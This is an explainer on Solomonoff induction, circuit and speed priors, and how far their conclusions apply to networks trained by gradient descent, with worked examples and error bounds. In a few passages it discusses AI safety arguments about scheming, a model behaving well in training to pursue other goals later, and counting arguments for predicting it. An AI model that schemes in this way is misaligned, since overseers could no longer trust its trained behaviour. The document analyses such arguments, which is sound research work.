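# Solomonoff induction, the circuit prior and gradient descent: when conclusions about ideal learners apply to trained networks

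## What an ideal learner is, and the four steps from it to a trained network

Solomonoff induction, proposed by Ray Solomonoff in 1964, is a mathematical method for predicting how a sequence of data will continue. It treats every possible computer program as a candidate explanation of the data, gives short programs more weight than long ones, and bases each prediction on the programs that have done well so far. The circuit prior is a related scheme that weighs logic circuits instead of programs, giving less weight to circuits with more gates. Both define ideal learners. Nobody can run either in full, but mathematicians can prove things about how they behave.

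Neural networks, which underlie nearly all current AI systems, learn by a different procedure, gradient descent. Researchers still apply conclusions about the ideal learners to them. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, cites six papers from 2024 and 2025 that use the method to help explain deep learning. In AI safety, some writers have reasoned from the ideal learners about scheming, which means behaving well in training to pursue other goals later. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, see evidence that the most advanced AI systems roughly approximate Solomonoff induction. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that neural networks look nothing like it. The question is when a result about a learner that nobody can build supports a prediction about what gradient descent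 will produce.

### Hypotheses, priors and posteriors

A hypothesis is a rule that might have produced the data, such as a function from inputs to outputs. A Bayesian learner starts with a list of hypotheses and a prior, which gives each hypothesis a weight before any data come in. The weights add up to at most 1. The learner updates these weights as data arrive, and the updated weights form the posterior.

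In the simplest case a hypothesis either fits the data or contradicts them. The learner crosses out every hypothesis that contradicts the data and scales up the rest until they add up to 1:

posterior weight of h = prior weight of h ÷ total prior weight of all hypotheses that fit

Suppose three hypotheses have prior weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the data contradict the first. The learner rules it out and rescales the other two weights so that they sum to 1, which gives 0.6 and 0.4. When hypotheses give probabilities instead of definite answers, the learner multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability it gave to what happened, then rescales. For example, suppose two forecasters start with equal weight, and one gives rain a probability of 0.8 and the other 0.4. If it rains, the first ends up with twice the weight of the second. To predict, the learner averages the hypotheses' predictions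 by weight.

In the first example, the ratio between the probabilities of the two surviving hypotheses was 3 to 2 both before and after the data. Data cannot change this ratio when the hypotheses fit equally well, so any preference between them has to come from the prior. In any learner, such a preference is called inductive bias.

### Why every learner needs a bias

Ebtekar and colleagues use a small example to show what happens when a learner tries to avoid a bias by giving every hypothesis the same weight. The task is to learn a function f that takes a whole number from 0 to 18 and returns a whole number in the same range. The learner sees that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, and must predict f(0).

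Sixteen inputs remain unseen, and each can have any of 19 outputs, so 19¹⁶ functions fit the data, about 288 quintillion. Exactly 19¹⁵ of them return 0 at input 0, and the same number return each of the other outputs, 1 to 18. A learner that weights all functions equally therefore gives every answer a probability of 1/19, as it did before seeing any data. In general, with n inputs, k outputs and m observed points, kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit the data, and each possible output at an unseen point comes from kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of them. This is a simple version of the No Free Lunch theorem.

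Most people would answer 0, because f(x) = x fits the data. If one takes remainders after division by 19, f(x) = x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 also fits, and it gives 9. Restricting the learner to a small family of functions does not determine the answer by itself, because the answer depends on which family is chosen. The families a₁x + a₀ and x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀ have 361 members each, but only f(x) = x fits in the first and only the cubic above fits in the second. The second family looks contrived to a human reader, but that judgement is already an inductive bias. Allowing all polynomials up to the third degree does not determine the answer either, because 19 of them fit the three points and each gives a different value at 0.

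The theorem still applies when a learner is tested on held-out data. If the learner randomly draws functions that fit the training data until one also fits the held-out points, that function is still random everywhere else. Past experience cannot be the ultimate source of bias either. Ebtekar and colleagues treat each past problem as a single data point whose output is a whole function. By the same count, every function for the next problem remains equally common among the continuations.

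The no free lunch theorem assumes that all functions count equally, which need not be true of the world. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, state it for a uniform distribution. Goldblum and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that real learning problems share a good deal of structure and that the biases of neural networks suit it. If so, the theorem matters little in practice, but a learner still needs a bias, and Sterkenburg stresses that any bias which helps in some circumstances will hurt in others. Ebtekar and colleagues reply to Goldblum and colleagues that trusting a bias because it has worked in the past is itself an inference to which the theorem applies. They prefer to defend Solomonoff induction with a different theorem, which states that no realistic rival with the same information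 can do much better.

### How a network learns, and where its bias might lie

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights (not the weight that a prior gives to a hypothesis). The network multiplies its inputs by some of these weights, adds up the results, passes each sum through a simple curve called the activation function, and repeats this over several layers. Training starts from random weights. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers on the training examples. Gradient descent uses calculus to find the direction in which a small change to all the weights lowers the loss fastest, makes that change, and repeats the process. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the direction from a few examples at a time.

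Nobody writes down a prior at any stage, and the process ends with one setting of the weights, and so one function, whereas a Bayesian learner keeps a weighted list of functions. Yet networks must have a strong inductive bias. They usually have many more weights than training examples, so the data leave a huge range of functions open. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, cite an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, who gave random labels to the images in a standard collection. Networks memorised the random labels almost as quickly as they learned the true ones. The networks could therefore express functions that don't generalise, yet when trained on the true labels they ended up with functions that generalise well.

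Researchers disagree about where this bias comes from. In *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, Mingard and colleagues (2019) study the bias present before training begins and name the architecture as one source. According to *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026), most explanations of why networks favour simple functions focus on the loss function and gradient descent, but the choice of activation function also matters.

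### Functions, weights and programs

In the example with 19 values, we counted functions. We can also count settings of a network's weights, or programs and circuits, and the three counts can give different results for the same data.

Suppose the input and output are each either 0 or 1, and the learner has seen that input 0 gives output 0. Two functions fit, "always 0" and "copy the input". For input 1, the first predicts 0 and the second predicts 1, so counting the functions that fit doesn't favor either prediction.

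Now suppose a tiny network computes the output. It has two weights, w and b, each of which can be −1, 0 or 1. It returns 1 if w·x + b is greater than 0, and otherwise 0. Of the nine possible settings, the six in which b is 0 or −1 return 0 at input 0. Among these six, only w = 1 with b = 0 copies the input. The other five always return 0.

For the third count, take circuits made of AND, OR and NOT gates, with x as the only input. A bare wire copies x and needs no gates. "Always 0" needs two gates, as in x AND (NOT x). Among circuits with at most one gate, three fit the data (the bare wire, x AND x, and x OR x), and all of them copy the input.

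| What one counts | "Always 0" | "Copy the input" | Prediction for input 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions | 1 | 1 | 0 or 1, equally likely |
| Settings of the two weights | 5 | 1 | 0, with probability 5/6 |
| Circuits with at most one gate | 0 | 3 | 1 |

The example is artificial, and a free wire that always carries 0 would change the last row. Programs are like circuits here, except that infinitely many programs compute each function, because a programmer can always add lines that do nothing. Counting them therefore can't distinguish between functions, so we have to weight programs by length.

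The parameter-function map, as Valle Pérez and colleagues call it, takes each setting of the weights to the function the network computes with those weights. Gradient descent changes the weights, but people care about the function. The map also turns any probability distribution over weights into a prior over functions, called the weight prior. In the tiny network, with all nine settings equally likely, "always 0" has a prior of 5/9, "always 1" has 2/9, and "copy the input" and "reverse the input" have 1/9 each.

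Counting functions gives wrong answers for real networks. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 training problems. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so nearly all functions that fit the training problems get most of the others wrong. A uniform draw from the fitting functions would practically never produce a network that can add, but the trained networks did generalise to new problems. That leaves weights, and programs or circuits, as the serious candidates for what to count, and the ideal learners count programs or circuits.

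### The four steps

Four steps separate a theorem about Solomonoff induction from a claim about a trained network. This division is the report's own and isn't taken from the literature. An argument that begins from random weights needs only steps 3 and 4, but a conclusion must still hold after each step its argument uses.

Step 1 goes from unlimited programs to programs or circuits with limited resources. In Solomonoff induction, a program's weight depends on its length, not its running time. A program of a few hundred bits that runs for a trillion steps keeps all its weight, but a network that performs a billion operations per answer cannot compute the program's output unless some shortcut exists. Conclusions that rest on such programs do not carry over to the network. The circuit prior already takes part of this step, because every gate lowers a circuit's weight. The size of the gap also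 depends on how people use the network. A language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers can compute for longer, which Ebtekar and colleagues regard as a move toward a universal machine, a computer that can run any program.

Step 2 goes from limited programs or circuits to the random weights of a fixed network. It requires that functions with short programs or small circuits also take up a large share of the possible weight settings. This fails in the tiny network, where "copy the input" has the smallest circuit but is computed by only one weight setting in nine. The requirement may hold better in larger networks. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a proof by Buzaglo and colleagues that, in wide networks, functions that a much narrower network could also compute take up a disproportionately large share of the weight settings. They add that nobody yet knows whether this extends to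 short programs in general.

Step 3 goes from Bayesian updating to gradient descent. The Bayesian counterpart of training is to draw weights at random and keep only those that fit the data. Gradient descent follows one path from one starting point and stops when the loss is low, so it may reach some solutions more often than their share of the weights would suggest. The tiny network shows the difference if we replace gradient descent with a search that lowers b one unit at a time until the data fit. This search ends at "copy the input" from two of the nine possible starting points, while the Bayesian method selects it one time in six. Step 3 therefore requires an assumption, which Valle Pérez and colleagues state openly and call informal, that SGD samples the settings with zero training error close to uniformly. In its favour, they note that networks also generalise when trained by other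 methods, some of which use no gradients. If instead the bias comes mainly from gradient descent itself, as many of the explanations in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* suggest, then a theorem about random weights does not cover the main cause.

Step 4 goes from a general preference for simplicity to a prediction about one particular property, such as scheming. A general preference ranks two hypotheses only if someone can say which is simpler and by how much. The usual measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string or function. This length depends on the universal machine, which sets the programming language. Lattimore and Hutter note that changing the machine shifts the measure by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the string. The constant hardly matters for long strings, but it can determine which of two specific hypotheses is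 simpler. If one program is 10 bits shorter than another, Solomonoff induction gives it 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times the weight, but a change of machine that adds 20 bits to that program and none to the other reverses the order. Ebtekar and colleagues observe that any prior amounts to a preference for simplicity in some description language, because one can always design a code that gives short descriptions to whatever the prior favours. The claim that networks prefer simple functions therefore has little content until someone specifies the measure. Valle Pérez and colleagues compared several measures on the functions of a small network and found that they correlated imperfectly.

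Scheming raises a further difficulty because many different hypotheses share this property. Predicting it requires comparing their total weight with that of all the other hypotheses that fit the training data. Counting arguments are attempts to make this comparison. In the general form given by *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, a draw from it will probably be an X unless there is strong reason to expect a Y. Anyone who uses this form has to say whether the space consists of functions, weights or programs, and how closely training resembles a draw from it.

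## How Solomonoff induction works

*A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (Solomonoff, 1964) based the prior probability of a sequence on the lengths of the inputs that make a universal machine print it. The paper discussed four models of induction and offered few rigorous results. Sterkenburg credits Leonid Levin, a student of Andrei Kolmogorov, with making the framework precise around 1970.

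### A machine fed with coin flips

The machine is a monotone Turing machine, a simple computer with an input tape, an output tape and some working memory. It reads its input one bit at a time from left to right and cannot go back. It writes its output the same way, so it can never change a bit it has written. A universal machine U of this type can simulate all the others. If the input starts with the code for some machine T, U prints whatever T would print on reading the rest.

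Now fill the input tape with fair coin flips. The Solomonoff prior of a string x, written M(x), is the probability that U's output begins with x. Any particular program of k bits has a probability of 2⁻ᵏ of appearing at the start of the tape, so

M(x) = the sum of 2^−|p| over all programs p that make U print x first

where |p| is the length of p in bits. The sum includes only minimal programs, which end at the last bit that U has read when it finishes writing x. Otherwise the same coin flips would count many times over. Having seen x, the learner predicts that the next bit will be 1 with probability M(x1) ÷ M(x), where x1 stands for x followed by a 1.

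A string can have a high prior because one short program prints it or because many longer ones do. A single 10-bit program contributes 2⁻¹⁰ to the sum, while 4,096 programs of 20 bits contribute 2⁻⁸, four times as much. Kolmogorov complexity, K, depends only on the shortest program. The two quantities are closely related, but Sterkenburg notes that the length of the shortest program for x does not equal −log₂ M(x), even up to a constant.

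K is small for strings with a pattern. A program that prints a million zeros needs a fixed set of instructions and at most about 20 bits to encode the number one million. Most strings can't be compressed much. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one string in 1,024 has a program more than 10 bits shorter than the string itself.

### A worked example

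Suppose a toy machine recognises only four codes and prints nothing on any other input. "Zeros" has a 3-bit code and prints 0 forever. "Copy" has a 4-bit code and prints the rest of the input tape unchanged. "Alternate" has a 5-bit code and prints 010101… forever. "Repeat 011" has a 6-bit code and prints 011011… forever. The learner sees the bits 0, 1, 0, 1 one at a time. The table gives the weight of each program in 256ths.

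| Program | Before any data | After 0 | After 01 | After 010 | After 0101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros (3 bits) | 32 | 32 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy (4 bits) | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Alternate (5 bits) | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Repeat 011 (6 bits) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 60 | 52 | 16 | 10 | 9 |
| Probability that the next bit is 1 | 13% | 31% | 38% | 90% | 6% |

Zeros, Alternate and Repeat 011 each keep their full weight until they print a wrong bit, and then they lose all of it. Copy, which is in effect the hypothesis that the data are random, prints the coin flips that follow its code. Each flip has a one-half chance of matching the data, so each new bit halves Copy's weight.

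The prediction in each column is the number of units on a 1 divided by the total number of units. For example, after 01, half of Copy's 4 units and all 4 of Repeat 011's are on a 1, which makes 6 out of 16, or 38%. By the end, Alternate has 8 of the 9 remaining units. It is the shortest program that fits the data, though at the start it was neither the shortest overall nor the one with the most weight.

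Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, distinguish deterministic programs, such as Alternate, from samplers, such as Copy, which use further input bits as a source of randomness. Because the sum includes samplers, Solomonoff induction can learn random processes as well as fixed patterns. For example, a sampler for a coin biased towards 1 would read random bits and print 1 more often than 0.

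### The same prior as a mixture of sources

Every program for U consists of a code for some machine followed by input for that machine. We can therefore group the terms of M(x) by machine:

M(x) = the sum over all machines T of 2^−|code of T| × ν_T(x)

Here ν_T(x) is the probability that T's output begins with x when its input consists of coin flips. The formula is a Bayesian mixture in which each machine is a hypothesis about the source of the data, with a prior weight that depends on the length of its code. In the toy example, Copy has a prior weight of 2⁻⁴ and gives every string of n bits a probability of 2⁻ⁿ.

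Levin defined the prior from this direction, as a weighted sum over all "semi-computable semimeasures". A semimeasure is like a probability distribution, except that the probabilities of x0 and x1 may add up to less than the probability of x, because a machine may print x and then nothing more. *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (Wood, Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) shows that M always has such a gap. For any program that prints x and continues, there is a slightly longer program that runs the first one until it has printed x and then stops. Rescaling M can close the gap, as the table does for the first bit by dividing by 60 instead of 256.

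Semi-computable means that a program can approach the value from below. An algorithm can approximate M(x) by running all programs side by side, a few steps at a time, and adding 2^−|p| whenever some program p prints x. The total rises towards M(x) and never exceeds it, but nobody can tell in general how far below M(x) it still is, so nobody can compute the Solomonoff prior exactly.

These two allowances let a program list all the hypotheses, because listing every monotone machine also lists every semi-computable semimeasure. No program can list all and only the computable probability distributions, because that would require determining in advance which machines will stop producing output.

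Mathematicians had long known that Solomonoff's and Levin's constructions agree up to a constant factor. Wood and colleagues proved that the two constructions define exactly the same class of priors, ignoring the empty string. So choosing different positive weights for the mixture is equivalent to choosing a different universal machine, provided the weights are semi-computable.

### The error bound

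The main guarantee uses a score called log loss. The learner's loss on each bit is −log₂ of the probability it gave that bit, so the loss is zero for a probability of 1, one bit for 1/2 and two bits for 1/4. Adding these losses is the same as multiplying the probabilities and then taking −log₂ of the product. Each probability is a ratio, either M(x1) ÷ M(x) or M(x0) ÷ M(x), and the product of these ratios over a whole string is the string's prior probability. The total loss on a string x is therefore −log₂ M(x).

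Take any semi-computable source ν, and let K(ν) be the length of the shortest code for a machine that generates data according to ν. The mixture contains this machine with a weight of 2^−K(ν), and none of its other terms is negative. Therefore, for every string x,

M(x) ≥ 2^−K(ν) × ν(x)

This property is called dominance. Taking logarithms gives

−log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ ν(x) + K(ν)

The left side is the total loss of Solomonoff induction. The first term on the right is the total loss of a forecaster that uses ν from the beginning. Solomonoff induction can therefore lose at most K(ν) bits more than this forecaster, however long the sequence gets. The bound holds for each individual sequence, not only on average.

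If the source in the toy example is Alternate, a forecaster who knows this loses nothing. The learner loses 0.21, 1.70, 0.68 and 0.15 bits on the four observations, for a total of 2.74 bits. As long as the pattern continues, the total cannot exceed log₂(60/8), or 2.91 bits, because Alternate keeps its original 8 units. The bound given by the length of Alternate's code is looser, at 5 bits.

A more realistic source might have a shortest code of 1,000 bits. Over a million predictions, the extra loss then averages at most 0.001 bits per prediction. If the source is deterministic, the learner can give the correct bit a probability of 1/2 or less at most 1,000 times, because each time adds at least one bit to the loss.

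*Sequential Predictions based on Algorithmic Complexity* proves a related bound on the errors in the learner's probabilities. The error at each step is the squared difference between the learner's probability and the true probability, summed over the possible next bits. For a computable source μ, the expected total error over an infinite sequence is at most K(μ) × ln 2, plus a constant. Because this total is finite, the error at each step must shrink towards zero, so the predictions approach the true probabilities. If K(μ) = 1,000, the bound is about 693, ignoring the constant. Being off by 0.1 in both probabilities adds 0.02 to the total, so on average this can happen at no more than about 35,000 steps.

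The forecaster in these comparisons may itself be a learner. Troiani and Murfet take a statistical model with adjustable parameters and, under some technical conditions, construct a single program that imitates Bayesian learning with it. The program uses its random bits to choose a small region of the parameter space, and it narrows this region as it prints more data. The approximation error at step t is at most 1/t² in natural-log units, so the errors total less than π²/6, or about 2.4 bits. Dominance then implies that, on any amount of data, Solomonoff induction's total loss exceeds the Bayesian learner's by at most the length of this program plus 2.4 bits.

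### What the bound assumes about the data

Many guarantees in machine learning assume independent examples from one fixed distribution. The derivation above doesn't need this assumption, because it compares the probabilities that M and ν assign to the whole string. Each bit's distribution under ν can depend on all earlier bits and can change over time. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses this generality to model agents whose environments keep changing because they contain other learning agents.

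The bound limits the total loss but not when it occurs. For example, a source might print about a million 0s and then only 1s. A program for this source must specify when to switch, which typically takes about 20 bits for a number of this size. Until the switch, a program that prints 0 forever fits the data equally well and doesn't need this number, so it outweighs the switching program by roughly a million to one. The learner therefore predicts 0 with great confidence and loses about 20 bits on the first 1, which the bound allows.

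The bound also applies to learning to match labels to inputs, which is what most neural networks do. *From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) considers a learner that predicts each label from its input and all earlier examples. If a program generated the labels, the expected total loss is at most the length of the shortest such program plus the unavoidable loss from any randomness in the labels. The bound holds however the inputs are chosen, even if they begin with animals photographed outdoors and later switch to animals photographed indoors.

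The bound gives no assurance about a learner that stops updating when training ends, as trained networks usually do. It applies to a learner that keeps updating, and even that learner's losses may all come just after the switch to a new kind of input. For example, if two programs agree on every outdoor photograph and disagree indoors, the learner's first indoor predictions depend on the programs' prior weights.

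The guarantee can be read as a comparison with other forecasters or as a claim that Solomonoff induction finds the true probabilities. The comparison holds for any data. Solomonoff induction does at most K(ν) bits worse than any semi-computable forecaster ν, although all of these forecasters may do badly. The claim about true probabilities requires the true source to be among the hypotheses, a condition that Meulemans and colleagues call a grain of truth. Sterkenburg finds it hard to evaluate the assumption that nature only produces computable sources. He takes the comparison with other prediction methods more seriously, because people can only use methods they can compute, but he objects that Solomonoff induction is not computable.

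The source must also be simple enough for the bound to be useful. If its shortest code has a trillion bits, the bound allows one extra bit of loss on each of the first trillion predictions. A forecaster that always predicts 50% loses one bit per prediction, so the theorem doesn't guarantee any learning from a deterministic source during those trillion predictions.

### Changing the machine

The invariance theorem is the reason why a change of machine shifts K by at most a constant. Let U and V be two universal machines, and let c be the length of a program that makes U imitate V. Any program for V becomes a program for U if we put these c bits in front of it. Therefore, for every string x,

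K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c

The same argument with U and V swapped gives a constant for imitating U on V. The Solomonoff priors satisfy a matching inequality, M_U(x) ≥ 2⁻ᶜ × M_V(x), so a learner that uses U loses at most c bits more in total than one that uses V. If c is 2,000, the extra loss over a million predictions averages at most 0.002 bits per prediction.

Solomonoff's 1964 paper already indicated this result. Sterkenburg counts Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin as the three independent founders of the theory of program length.

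The theorem doesn't limit c if we can choose the machines after seeing the string. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) notes that a sufficiently bad choice of machine can make the error bounds arbitrarily large. Two learners whose total losses differ by a limited amount can also still disagree on some sequences. Sterkenburg reports that for any two Solomonoff predictors there are sequences on which their predictions never settle on the same values.

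### Simplicity from counting alone

Some of the preference for simplicity in the weight 2^−|p| is unavoidable, because the weights cannot add up to more than 1. At most 1,000 programs can have a weight of 1/1,000 or more, so in any infinite list of programs the weights must eventually become tiny. This constraint alone creates only a very weak preference for simplicity, since a prior can still favour long programs over short ones up to any length we like.

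Sterkenburg points out that the error bound follows from dominance alone, so any mixture that gives source number i a positive weight w(i) loses at most −log₂ w(i) bits more than that source. He concludes that the theory does not show that simplicity makes prediction succeed. But choosing the weights 2^−|p| does give the small bounds to sources with short codes.

This particular weighting also arises when nobody prefers short programs at all. Fix a length T and give every string of T bits the same prior weight, 2⁻ᵀ. Suppose the machine can run a certain program after reading only k bits. The remaining T − k bits can then be anything, because the machine never reads them. There are 2ᵀ⁻ᵏ ways to fill them in, so the program appears in 2ᵀ⁻ᵏ of the 2ᵀ strings, and its share of the prior is

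2ᵀ⁻ᵏ ÷ 2ᵀ = 2⁻ᵏ

The table above contains an example with T = 8. There are 256 strings of 8 bits, and the weights in the table count how many of them run each program. Zeros uses 3 bits and leaves 5 free, so it has 32 copies. Alternate has 8 copies and Repeat 011 has 4. Copy has 16, but it prints its remaining bits, so each observation rules out half of the copies that are left. The learner could have reached the same weights by listing all 256 strings, weighting them equally and crossing out those that contradicted the data.

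Bushnaq uses this argument to derive the bound for labelled data. His prior is uniform over programs of length T, and he shows that the function that generated the labels gets at least about 2⁻ᴷ of the prior, where K is the length of its shortest program. Its share may be larger, because padded copies of other programs that compute the same function also count towards it. T must be at least K for the shortest program to fit.

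The argument also works if the machine stops every program after a fixed number of steps. Unread bits take no time to run, so a short program that finishes within the limit keeps all its copies. Bushnaq's bound then compares the learner with programs that fit within the limits on time and memory. If the true source exceeds those limits, the learner can still come within K(q) bits of any efficient approximation q, but q's own errors also count toward the learner's total error.

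For a neural network, weight settings take the place of strings, and the parameter-function map takes the place of the machine. Bushnaq obtains a similar bound for networks by measuring volumes of weight settings instead of counting strings. In the tiny network from the earlier example, w acts like an unread bit when b = −1, because the network returns 0 on both inputs whether w is −1, 0 or 1. These are three of the five settings that give "always 0".

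The machine that runs the programs is designed so that unread bits have no effect. A network normally uses all its weights in every calculation, and a weight becomes free only when the values of other weights make it irrelevant, as b = −1 does here. The count for programs therefore applies to networks only if functions with short programs also leave many of a network's weights free to vary without changing the function.

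## The circuit prior and other priors that charge for computation

Solomonoff induction does not penalize running time, so programs that run far too long for a network to imitate keep their full weight. Several other priors lower a hypothesis's weight according to the computation it needs, though by very different amounts.

### Boolean circuits

A Boolean circuit turns n input bits into one output bit. It consists of gates, each of which combines two signals into a new one. A signal is either an input bit or the result of an earlier gate. Signals never loop back, so each gate works exactly once for each n-bit input. The size of a circuit is its number of gates. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output.

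For example, an XOR gate returns 1 if exactly one of its two signals is 1. Three XOR gates can determine whether the number of 1s among four bits is odd. If the gates form a chain, with each gate after the first bringing in one more bit, the depth is 3. If two gates each handle a pair of bits and the third combines their results, the depth is 2.

In *A Circuit Complexity Formulation of Algorithmic Information Theory*, Wyeth and Sturtivant (2023) build circuits from NAND gates alone. A NAND gate returns 0 if both inputs are 1 and otherwise returns 1. Four NAND gates can compute XOR, so changing the type of gate multiplies a circuit's size by a small factor. Changing the universal machine instead adds a constant to program length, and that constant can be large. Wyeth and Sturtivant consider it an advantage that circuits don't require choosing a universal machine.

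### A circuit prior written out

To draw a circuit from the prior that Wyeth and Sturtivant had in mind, first draw a size g with probability 2^−(g+1), then pick one of the N(g) circuits of that size at random. A particular circuit with g gates therefore has the weight

2^−(g+1) ÷ N(g)

and the prior of a function is the sum of the weights of all circuits that compute it.

We can list the smallest circuits with a single input x by hand. In the table, we number the gates, ignore the order of a gate's two signals, and let the output come from the input or any gate, so some gates may have no effect on the output.

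| Gates | Probability of this size | Circuits | "Copy the input" | "Reverse the input" | "Always 1" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/8 | 9 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

Up to this size, "copy the input" has a weight of about 0.68, "reverse the input" 0.18 and "always 1" 0.01. "Always 0" has no weight yet because it needs three NAND gates, though it was the most common function in the tiny network described earlier.

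We can describe a larger circuit by listing the two signals that each gate uses. There are at most n + g signals to choose from, so each gate takes up to 2 × log₂(n + g) bits, and the whole list takes up to about 2g × log₂(n + g). Most circuits can't be described in far fewer bits. Wyeth and Sturtivant show this by counting only the circuits in which every gate after the first uses the previous gate's result. There are at least g! of these (the product of all whole numbers up to g), and log₂ g! is roughly g log₂ g. A typical circuit therefore takes on the order of g log g bits once g is at least as large as n. For 100 inputs and 1,000 gates, their formulas give between about 9,000 and 18,000 bits.

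A function's weight falls at least exponentially with the size of its smallest circuit. If that circuit has s gates, the function's total weight is at most 2⁻ˢ, the probability of drawing a size of s or more gates. This bound holds however many circuits compute the function. The total weight is also at least the weight of the smallest circuit alone, which is 2 to the minus some multiple of s log s.

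The formula 2^−(g+1) is one possible choice. Wyeth and Sturtivant compare choosing a formula to choosing a universal machine, and they have no theorem that limits how much the choice of formula matters.

They do prove an error bound for a simpler learner that always uses the smallest circuit that fits the data. If the next answer contradicts every circuit of that size, the new smallest circuit that fits must have at least one more gate. If the true function has a circuit of s gates, this can happen at most s times. For example, a function of 20 bits has about a million possible inputs, but if 200 gates can compute it, the learner makes at most 200 such errors over all of them. The bound doesn't count errors from ties, where the smallest circuits disagree and the learner has to guess.

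### Parity and repetition

The parity of n bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. A program can compute it by keeping one bit and flipping it whenever it reads a 1. The program's length doesn't depend on n, apart from the few bits it may need to state n. A circuit needs n − 1 XOR gates, because fewer two-input gates cannot connect all n inputs to the output. Under the circuit prior above, the parity of 1,000 bits therefore has a weight of at most 2⁻⁹⁹⁹.

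This can change what the learner predicts. Suppose each training input has 1,000 bits, but only the first ten vary and the rest are always 0. The label is the parity of the input. "Parity of all the bits" and "parity of the first ten bits" both fit the training data. The second needs only nine XOR gates, or 36 NAND gates, so the circuit prior gives it more than 2²⁰⁰ times the weight of the first. A learner with this prior would confidently ignore a 1 in position 500. Under the program prior, the two hypotheses have similar weights, and the parity of all the bits may well have more, since a program that stops after ten bits has to contain the number ten.

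The gap is wider when a computation repeats an operation many times. Suppose an operation that scrambles 64 bits needs 500 gates and is repeated a million times. A program contains the instructions for the operation once, plus the number of repetitions, which takes about 20 bits. A circuit has no loops, so it needs a new copy of the 500 gates for each repetition, or 500 million gates. Its weight is at most 2^−500,000,000. The circuit can be much smaller if the repetitions have a shortcut. For example, adding 3 a million times is the same as adding 3 million once.

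A long-running simulation is another case where a short program may correspond to a very large circuit. The program needs only the laws that govern each step, the starting state and the number of steps. A circuit needs gates at every step for every part of the state that changes, so simulating T steps on S bits of memory takes on the order of T × S gates. Wyeth and Sturtivant give this as the reason for the difference in size.

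The reverse doesn't happen, because a program can always contain a list of a circuit's gates and a short routine that works through them. A function with a small circuit therefore also has a fairly short program. But the circuit prior depends only on the number of gates, so it gives a circuit of 999 gates with patternless wiring the same weight as a chain of 999 XOR gates. The program prior can give the patternless circuit far less weight, because the program has to list the wiring, which may take thousands of bits.

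A circuit also accepts inputs of only one length. The parity program works on 1,001 bits as well as on 1,000, but a circuit built for 1,000 bits has no input for the extra bit. Wyeth and Sturtivant therefore need a separate prior for each length, and they have found no natural way to extend their theory to infinite sequences.

### Charging programs for time

Other priors keep programs but take their running time into account. The bluntest option is a time limit. *Constructive Separations and Their Consequences* (2022) uses such a measure, Kᵗ, the length of the shortest program that prints a string within t steps. Levin's Kt needs no limit. It adds the logarithm of the running time to the length:

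Kt(x) = the smallest value of L + log₂ t over all programs that print x

where L is a program's length in bits and t is the number of steps it takes to print x. Each doubling of the running time costs one bit, so a million steps cost about 20 bits and a trillion steps about 40.

Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, turn Kt into a prior by giving each program of length L that runs for t steps a weight of 2⁻ᴸ ÷ t. Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior, from 2002, is based on a procedure that runs all programs in phases. In phase i, every program of length L up to i runs for 2^(i−L) steps. A program therefore finishes in roughly phase L + log₂ t, which is the quantity that Kt minimizes. Schmidhuber weights the program's output by 2⁻ⁱ for the phase and by 2⁻ᴸ for the length. Length therefore counts twice, and Filan and colleagues show that the total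 weight is the sum of 2^(−2L) ÷ t, up to a constant factor.

The difference can reverse the ranking of two programs. Suppose program A is 100 bits long and takes 2⁴⁰ steps, about a trillion, while program B is 120 bits long and takes 2¹⁰ steps, about a thousand.

| Prior | Weight of a program | Program A | Program B | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff | 2⁻ᴸ | 2⁻¹⁰⁰ | 2⁻¹²⁰ | A, by 2²⁰ |
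| Filan and colleagues | 2⁻ᴸ ÷ t | 2⁻¹⁴⁰ | 2⁻¹³⁰ | B, by 2¹⁰ |
| Schmidhuber | 2^−2L ÷ t | 2⁻²⁴⁰ | 2⁻²⁵⁰ | A, by 2¹⁰ |

If A has no shortcut and each of its steps needs at least one gate, the circuit prior gives A's function a weight of at most 2 to the minus one trillion, so B gets far more weight. All of these program priors are therefore much closer to Solomonoff's than to the circuit prior. Filan and colleagues prove that, under their prior, all the strings that no program can print within t steps have a total weight of at most 1/t. For a million steps, that bound is one in a million, whereas under the circuit prior all the functions that need more than a million gates have a total weight of less than 2 to the minus one million.

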